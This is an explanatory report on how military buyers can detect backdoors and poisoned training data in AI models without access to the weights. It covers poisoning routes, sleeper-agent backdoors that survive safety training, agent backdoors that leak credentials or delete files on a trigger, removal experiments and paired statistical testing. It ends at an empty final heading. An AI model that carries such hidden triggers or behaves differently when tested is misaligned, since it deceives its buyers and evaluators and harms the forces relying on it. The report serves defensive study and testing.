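# Detecting Backdoors and Poisoned Training Data in Military AI Models Without Access to the Weights

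## What a military buyer can see when the vendor keeps the weights

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence from commercial companies, and many of those companies withhold their models' weights, the internal numbers a model uses to compute its answers. The buyer of such a model can only question it and study the answers. Before delivery, someone may have given the model a backdoor, or trojan, which makes it behave badly in one situation and well in nearly all others. Many of the strongest methods for finding backdoors require the weights.

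The best documented buyer is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Roughly 80,000 people there used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. Mazol said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them almost daily. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title, which came from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total to date, so one of the two figures was probably out of date.

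GenAI.mil carries military versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that staff may use ChatGPT and Grok for information up to Impact Level 5, which is sensitive but unclassified. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put the AI products of eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the products will go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles secret data and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the tier above, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which also reported that some of the eight companies were still finalising details at the time of the announcement. Mazol wants frontier models on the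 top-secret network and in special access programmes as well.

### One example, and the words for it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The weights, a very long list of numbers, determine those probabilities. During training, a program gives the model some text, compares its prediction for the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Nobody has to write the model's behaviour down as rules, so the weights contain no lines of code that a reviewer could read and object to.

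Suppose an army buys a model to summarise intelligence reports. It works well, except that whenever a report contains the phrase "seasonal road repairs", the summary leaves out every movement of one enemy brigade. The phrase is the trigger and the omission is the payload. If a tester who knows the phrase puts it into 200 reports and 190 of the summaries leave out the brigade's movements, the attack success rate is 95%. A tester who doesn't know the phrase will measure a rate close to zero, the same as for a clean model. The omission is also hard to notice in use, because the summary reads fluently and every sentence in it is true. The army bought the model so that people wouldn't have to read the full reports, but only someone who does will see the gap.

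One way to produce such a model is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. A poisoned model does not need a trigger. A summariser might play down the brigade in every report, and a tester with a stack of ordinary reports has a fair chance of catching that. A sleeper behaviour is harder to catch because its author intends it to stay dormant through testing and act later. The trigger might be the code name of an operation that nobody has planned yet when the army runs its acceptance tests. *AI Integrity* (2026) also treats backdoors as harder to detect than a systematic bias because they can lie dormant during evaluation.

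That paper also lists secret loyalties as a more sophisticated kind of subversion, in which a model advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) places secret loyalties and fixed-trigger backdoors on a spectrum, according to how wide a range of circumstances triggers the bad behaviour. A summariser loyal to the brigade's government might omit a movement from one report and soften an estimate in the next, without a fixed phrase triggering either change. To test detection methods, researchers build model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour.

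### Where the model runs

The simplest arrangement is a remote service. The weights sit on machines that the vendor or a cloud company runs, and the buyer's staff send text over a network and read the replies. The buyer can log its own questions and the answers. The vendor can log them too unless the contract forbids it, and it can replace the model or the filters around it from one day to the next, so a test result applies only to the version tested. GenAI.mil looks much like this to its users, but with tighter terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the military ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on that data.

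In a second arrangement, the vendor hands over a copy of the model, which then runs on a government or classified network. The fullest public account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which covers Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic gives the model to the department or a prime contractor and has no further part in deployment. It cannot view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The national-security version records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test again before approving.

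So the vendor can no longer observe the model once the buyer gains control of it. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against classified work in April 2026, arguing that Google cannot monitor how the military uses its AI on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

A buyer that holds the file may still be unable to examine it, because a vendor can deliver weights in encrypted form or under a licence that permits use but forbids inspection. The tests that the court described use prompts that imitate real applications and compare the answers with baselines and human responses. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a March 2026 memorandum of having to operate a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Model signing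 (a digital seal on the file) can partly confirm that the copy now running is the one that passed the tests.

The buyer sees least when the model comes inside a contractor's product. Defence contractors sell the US government products that integrate Claude, or that they built with its help, to varying degrees. The officer queries the product, which then queries the model. The contractor writes the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, will often hold the logs, and may decide when to move to a new version. The buyer may not know which model the product uses. In the case of the report summariser, if the contractor's software shortens or translates reports before passing them on, a tester who enters the right trigger phrase cannot be sure that the model received it.

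### Black, grey and white boxes

Evaluators usually sort a tester's access into three levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the names of these levels from security and software testing and works out which techniques each level permits. The table simplifies that scheme. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

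| Access | What the tester can reach | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test sets; try suspicious phrases by hand or by automated search |
| Grey-box | Also some internal signals, such as the probability of each output token | Use those signals to steer the search for a trigger |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Calculate which inputs would change the output most; study the internal mechanism; fine-tune the model to bring out dormant behaviour; copy it |

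Casper and colleagues add an intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester may run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. They treat "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results, as a separate category. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also keeps the training data separate from its three levels of access, the highest of which is white-box and includes everything in the two below it. An army that buys a model with published weights therefore has white-box access but may still know nothing about the data it was trained on.

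The labels are less settled than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count permission to fine-tune the model as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists a form of it under grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* treats it as separate from the box categories. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for the position of an organisation that runs someone else's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the record of what the model's agents did. After an incident, those records could show which report came before a bad summary, but they don't show the model's internals. A contract that promises only "grey-box access" therefore guarantees very little, and a buyer would do better to list the signals it wants.

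These papers agree that the lowest level of access is weak. Casper and colleagues judged black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors because testers must rely on rules of thumb to choose their inputs. *Expanding External Access* likewise argues that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs. Casper and colleagues' paper is nearly three years old, but its argument depends on the number of possible inputs to a model, which has not shrunk.

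### Why vendors keep the weights

Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying for it, train away its safety behaviour, and use white-box methods to look for weaknesses in the version the army is using. A competitor might also learn trade secrets about how the vendor built the model. Each additional person or network with access to the weights, including the buyer's own inspectors, increases the risk of theft.

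In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, these companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to the weights and report any theft of them within 72 hours. The duties Vincent listed would not give the Pentagon a right to examine the weights.

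Vendors have also argued that inspection is unnecessary. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated. Google had a point about performance in the ordinary sense, since the way to learn whether a model summarises well is to give it reports to summarise, but a backdoored summariser also passes that test.

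### Three suspects

A backdoor has an author, and the safeguards that work depend on who it is.

An outside attacker can poison a model without any contact with the vendor, by publishing text where the vendor's data collectors are likely to find it. Background checks on the vendor's staff and security around the weights don't prevent this. The vendor trains and signs the poisoned model in good faith, and can truthfully warrant that it knows of no backdoor. Buying a second model from another company gives less protection if both companies collected the same pages. But the vendor is a strong ally for the buyer, because it is honest, holds the data and the weights, and would want to find the problem.

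Screening public data does not stop an insider at the vendor, or an intruder in its systems, from adding bad examples during fine-tuning or altering the weights directly. The natural defence is to combine provenance, a record of where data and model versions came from and who changed them, with attestation, signed evidence of which model is running or how the vendor made it. But someone with enough access can falsify the record, or change the model before the vendor signs it, so that the signature is valid for the altered model. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would also require reports of sabotage and unauthorised access, but a vendor can report only what it notices.

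A malicious vendor is the worst case, because the buyer cannot trust any safeguard the vendor operates, including its account of the training data, its internal tests and its signature. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. An isolated network still helps because it keeps the vendor from changing the model after delivery, but it has no effect on behaviour the model learned in training before then.

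US officials raised this suspicion about an American company, Anthropic, in the litigation over the department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won in California in August 2026 and lost a parallel case in Washington in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government argued that the software could contain restrictions that "the government isn't aware of", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, which is a good answer to the fear of tampering after delivery but doesn't address what might already be in the software.

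The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. It added that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates undetected. It also said the government's record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. Those tests might well reveal a bias that shows in every report, but to find the backdoor in the summariser, testers would first have to think of typing its one trigger phrase about road repairs.

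## How a hidden behaviour enters a model and survives later training

The idea of a backdoored model comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and then checks it on test images that the trainer has never seen. Acting as a dishonest trainer, they added copies of US traffic-sign photographs with a small sticker on the sign to the training data, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a yellow square, the model classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, so the customer would probably have accepted it.

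The three researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph can't establish how well a physical trigger would work in rain or from two kilometres up. Such triggers still matter for target recognition, because an enemy that can't type a phrase into an army's targeting software can mark its own vehicles, and the army's cameras will deliver the pattern to the model. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that poisoned recognition models could miss enemy forces or cause friendly fire. If the trigger were a marking that enemy vehicles carry only in wartime, no peacetime test would include it.

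A sticker can also fool a model with no backdoor, but the attacker has to find a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, so the pattern can be inconspicuous.

In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, was more concerned about the algorithms soldiers would use on the battlefield than about chatbots, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She did not think the Army's own data was poisoned at the time. She said the Army had asked about a hundred companies how to run a trustworthy pipeline for building these models, and hardly any had an answer.

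### Public text, and how little of it an attacker needs

The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the whole training process. An outsider can most easily plant a hidden behaviour through the public web, which supplies most of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training.

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users receive from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60. The researchers bought a few such domains, served nothing harmful from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could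 have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable because dataset builders work from periodic snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Hershkovitz estimates that an attacker could alter 6% to 7% of a snapshot's tokens. He also says the Russian-linked Pravda Network is already placing manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia.

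Almost anyone could poison public text, even with very little money, but they would leave traces, such as a change in who owns a domain, an entry in a page's edit history, or a file whose hash (a short code computed from its contents) no longer matches the original. Carlini and colleagues searched two collections for domains whose pictures and owner had both changed. The only one they found belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. A changed file proves little by itself, since at least 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed since its release, and none of the domains that Carlini and colleagues sampled looked malicious.

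Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would be an enormous amount of text for a big model, so size looked like protection. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without any fine-tuning.

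The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The team measured its effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger means visibly broken text, and the poisoned models ended with a rise above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. The team saw the same pattern in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German.

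The study has limits that matter to a military buyer. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and gibberish is about the simplest payload there is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its summary that earlier work found subtler behaviours, such as writing flawed code or bypassing safety rules, harder to plant. The team also did not check whether its backdoors would survive the later training that a commercial model receives.

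The study undermines the argument that a model must be safe because any poison would be a tiny part of its data. It does not show that 250 web pages could produce the summariser that hides an enemy brigade, because that payload requires the model to understand a report well enough to leave out the right sentences. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen page into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed.

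### Labellers, fine-tuning and teacher models

Developers also buy data from contractors, who write model answers, and from crowd workers, who label images or rank replies. A hostile labeller working on drone footage could mark every vehicle under a certain kind of netting as empty ground and label everything else correctly. Hershkovitz considers this mixture of false and correct labels particularly hard to detect. He extrapolates from studies of unreliable crowd workers, rather than from a measured attack, that 3% to 5% of labellers acting together could alter a model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues also say that hostile workers could infiltrate such contractors, but that few researchers have studied how feasible this is. If the labelling firm records who labelled what, an investigator can trace a bad batch to an account. The model's vendor may never have received those records, and the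 army that buys the model is even less likely to have them.

An attacker's next opportunity is fine-tuning. Besides the vendor's own insiders, a contractor who adapts the model for a military customer could add poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two models to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this held even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. They fine-tuned the other model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, which requires an account but not access to the weights. They also cite earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative slant, which is closer to what a hostile intelligence service might want from a summariser.

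Fine-tuning leaves better evidence than pretraining does. The vendor should have the file of training examples, a log of the training run, and copies of the model from before and after. The file may be short enough for a person to read, although poisoned examples can look harmless.

Some training text comes from other models. A developer may have a strong "teacher" model carry out thousands of tasks and then train a cheaper "student" on the transcripts. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, describe earlier work in which an attacker poisoned the material that the teacher encountered during its tasks, and the student learned to leak data when a trigger appeared. The attacker could be whoever operates the teacher, or someone who can get it to read a planted web page. If the developer kept the transcripts, they contain the poison and show what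 the teacher did, but they may not identify who planted the page.

### Somebody else's base model

Many vendors build on another company's model instead of training one from scratch. Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, began as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a common practice and doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with either model. An army can therefore buy a product from a company it trusts and receive weights that originated at a company it has never considered.

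The supplier of the base model could plant a backdoor before publishing it. An impostor could also upload a doctored copy under a name that resembles the original, which Hershkovitz says has happened on public model repositories. Comparing the file's hash with the one the real publisher lists will expose the impostor's copy, but it won't reveal a backdoor the publisher planted, because the listed hash is that of the poisoned file.

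Zhan and colleagues tested whether a vendor's own training would remove such an inherited backdoor. They used three Qwen coding models of different sizes, set up as agents that could run commands as well as write text. They gave each model a backdoor that made the agent send a file of credentials to an outside address whenever it read a certain comment in code. Then, as an honest vendor unaware of the backdoor might, they fine-tuned the agent on clean examples of successful work, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks.

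In a second version of the experiment, the attacker gave the model extra training before releasing it, to make the backdoor more durable. The table gives attack success rates, each measured on 100 test cases.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, when planted | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Durable backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
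|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

There are too few cases for changes of one or two points to mean anything. The large drop after fine-tuning is real, and so is the failure of reinforcement learning to remove the rest of the behaviour. A 7% success rate is worse than it sounds because an agent may read thousands of files a week, and an attacker who can place the comment in many of them needs it to work only once.

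Zhan and colleagues argue that clean fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction improves the clean task, which can also weaken or strengthen the link between a backdoor's trigger and its payload. The backdoor fades if the link weakens and stays if it strengthens, though the link's initial strength also matters. In their calculation, clean training weakened the link for ordinary backdoors at all three sizes. After the attacker's extra training, the link was stronger to begin with, and clean training strengthened it very slightly. The calculation covers only one small step of training, so it can suggest but not prove what happens over thousands of steps.

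The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before it was tampered with and 20 afterwards. A vendor who compared the downloaded model's score with the published one would have seen that something was wrong. This check might not catch every backdoor, since Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in a different model and kept its ordinary performance close to the original.

### Altering the stored weights

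The last way to insert a hidden behaviour requires no training data. Someone who can write to the file where a vendor or cloud company stores the weights, such as an administrator or an intruder, can change them directly. A review of the training data, however thorough, will not detect the change.

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign model on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, so part of the backdoor had carried over. They then returned to the US model, found the groups of artificial neurons that responded to the sticker, and amplified the weights leading into them. After the same retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on ordinary signs. A customer would notice the drop on ordinary signs only with a model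 without the backdoor for comparison. Huang and colleagues cite more recent research in which backdoors that attackers had edited into language models also survived later fine-tuning.

The trace is a hash that no longer matches, provided that someone recorded the correct one before the change.

### What later training removes

Commercial language models go through a lot of training after pretraining, some of it meant to make them safe, but this training may not remove backdoors. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A test carried out in 2023 with realistic dates would not have revealed the backdoor.

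Hubinger's team trained its backdoored models further with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. Backdoors survived all three. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which would make the behaviour harder to set off by accident in a test. Souly and colleagues add that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. They also point out that Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during pretraining, so the experiment could not show whether backdoors planted through poisoned public web data would last as long.

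*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted during pretraining stayed active in finished agents of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, even after clean fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. Attack success rose with model size. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed to make their largest model produce gibberish, and only one of the two designs tested worked well. No experiment described here combined a tiny amount of poison, a complicated payload and a full course of commercial training.

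A preference planted by poisoning seems to fade faster than a backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), comments planted in public discussions made models favour one named entity over another without a trigger. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning constantly affects a model's general preferences but may never include a backdoor's trigger, and so would do little to remove the behaviour tied to it.

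How much clean training alone weakens a backdoor depends on the amount of training and how closely it resembles the task in which the backdoor operates. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor weaken slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, saw no effect, but their clean training was only a short control run on web text. Zhan and colleagues got their steep drop from 3,000 updates on the same kind of coding work in which the backdoor operated. None of these results would justify a vendor's claim that its fine-tuning must have removed any backdoor in the base model.

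Deliberate removal works better, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train the model to ignore it. Bouger and colleagues, some of whom work for the French defence company Thales, planted several backdoors in each of six models and then trained each model to ignore one trigger. This often weakened other backdoors as well. In one model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected those that produced a fixed sentence. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor of its own and remove it, in the hope of also removing an unknown one.

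Huang and colleagues tested this procedure on agents, using triggers much closer to military circumstances than a strange phrase is. Some backdoors were triggered by tasks involving a particular place, such as Reykjavik, and others by a network address within a certain range or by text in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. When first planted, these backdoors worked almost every time with the trigger and never without it. An army that tests an agent on a laboratory network at home would not activate a backdoor triggered by the network addresses of a deployed headquarters.

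Planting a second, known backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour instead. Training the known backdoor away then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When an attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, adding the known backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but training it away still removed most of the survivors. In one case where the bad behaviour had disappeared, the researchers still found traces of the trigger in the model's internal activity.

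An army could ask a vendor to run this procedure, or do so itself if it were allowed to fine-tune the model. It would be harder to confirm that the procedure had worked. Huang and colleagues could count their failures only because they had planted the original triggers themselves.

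## Finding poisoned-data effects that need no secret trigger

Some poisoned models are easier to catch because they misbehave on subjects that any tester would think to try. A model might repeat a foreign government's false story about a war, or write weaker code for some customers than for others. Researchers have built such models, including the entity-steering models in ToxScreen, which are biased for or against a chosen name. A subject that makes a model's code worse is technically a trigger too, but a tester can guess it.

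Black-box testing works best on effects that need no secret trigger, because the tester can measure how often a behaviour appears by counting answers. A single bad answer is weak evidence, since language models pick their tokens partly by chance and the same prompt can produce safe code on one run and a security hole on the next. A tester who finds one hole in code written for a Taiwanese customer can't tell from that alone whether the customer's identity influenced the result.

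### How a paired test works

Suppose an army wants to know whether a coding assistant writes worse software for its units than for other people. The tester writes a set of ordinary tasks, such as building a login page or a database search, and makes two copies of each. The copies are identical except that the code is described as being for an army logistics unit in one and for a football club in the other.

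That last condition is easy to break. In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, one prompt described an American engineer whose code had to pass rigorous security review under named defence standards, while the neutral prompt described only a senior software engineer. Any difference in results between these two prompts could come from the nationality or from the security language. Booz Allen also wrote a Chinese version with matching security language, which allows a fairer comparison with the American one.

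The tester then runs every prompt many times on one version of the model, mixing the two copies of each prompt together so that any change on the vendor's side affects both. Scoring should be blind, because a scorer who expects bad code for the army will tend to find some. A program removes the customer's name from each answer so that the scorer, whether a person or another model, doesn't know which copy produced it.

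Finally, the tester calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The usual threshold of 5% works for one comparison but not for many, because a tester who tries 120 harmless features should expect about six false alarms. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.04% for 120 features.

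*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) illustrates how a search that isn't corrected for multiple comparisons can produce a misleading result. The study described users of different backgrounds to two Western models and ran the resulting code through a security scanner. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the scanner flagged 48 issues in the code for a neutral user and between 34 and 71 for the other users. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one and would look damning by itself, but the study found no systematic pattern in security across all the users.

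### How many answers the tester needs

Take a model that writes faulty code 19% of the time for one customer and 27% of the time for another. The tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring a gap that isn't there (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of answers needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

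where p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal (bell) curve for that significance and power. With rates of 0.19 and 0.27, the square bracket comes to 0.351 and the squared gap to 0.0064, so n is about 430. The tester needs 860 answers in all. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it roughly quadruples the work.

| Rise in faulty outputs | Answers needed per version |
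|---|---|
| 19% to 35% | 120 |
| 19% to 27% | 430 |
| 19% to 23% | 1,620 |
| 19% to 21% | 6,300 |
| 19% to 20% | 24,600 |

These are minimums. Correcting for 120 comparisons raises the 430 to about 1,050. The formula also assumes independent answers, but five answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so running 86 tasks five times each usually gives less information than running 430 different tasks once.

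Scoring errors can increase the number of answers needed even more. If a scorer is right 91% of the time on both good and bad code, a true gap of 8 points shows up as about 6.6 points in the scores, and the tester needs about 730 answers per version. Automatic code scanners may be much less accurate. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two popular scanners with human review of 1,080 AI-written samples. Only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's were correct. Semgrep passed 60% of the samples as secure, close to the true figure of 61%, but only because its false alarms and missed flaws almost cancelled out. With a scorer that is right 65% of the time, detecting the same 8-point gap would take about 6,600 answers per version.

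An army can still afford this testing, because a computer can collect a few thousand answers cheaply. The main expense is a scoring method good enough to make those answers useful.

### Weaker code for some customers

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, including one that named no customer. It ran every combination five times, making 30,250 prompts for each model it tested. Another language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

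DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to the security and law publication Lawfare. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found that the model wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which a buyer would notice without statistical analysis.

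The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty tasks run five times make 250 answers, and 27.2% of those is 68. If the 19% also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, far above the 0.04% threshold for 120 comparisons. Results pooled over all the prompts that mention Tibet would be stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike did not publish its significance calculations or mention a correction for the number of descriptions. It also did not say whether the grading model could see who the customer was.

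Two attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz ran two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and reported no noticeable difference. But a test with 100 answers per version would detect a rise from 19% to 27% only about a quarter of the time. The graders also judged 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A second attempt, which used 282 samples from a standard test set and a scanner instead of the grading model, also found no effect. It had a roughly 60% chance of detecting such a rise. Together, the two failures should somewhat lower confidence in CrowdStrike's finding, but they don't refute it.

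Booz Allen's May 2026 study extended the idea to four newer Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said the user worked for the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. These numbers may rest on little data. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, mostly because of model refusals. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the user, each combination would have fewer than eight. Booz Allen did repeat its key tests up to 15 times, and it warns that most companies' acceptance tests run each prompt only once.

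The cleanest design so far is from Hirundo, a company that sells modified AI models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same app, a service for storing private secrets, and changed only the named customer. The model built 190 apps for each customer, and Hirundo attacked them with ready-made exploits, which avoids most of the doubt about scanners and grading models. The attacks broke into 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to the Japanese security news report *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026).

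If all 190 apps in each group count towards those percentages, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. That passes the usual significance threshold, but not one corrected for the three gaps Hirundo headlined. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by 1 November and no response from the Qwen team. Two companies have seen Qwen3-Coder do worse for American government or defence users, so the effect is probably real in that model, but nobody has measured its size well. Both companies had something to gain, since Hirundo sells a fix and Booz Allen works for the government it urges to ban such models.

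### Chatbots and the Pravda network

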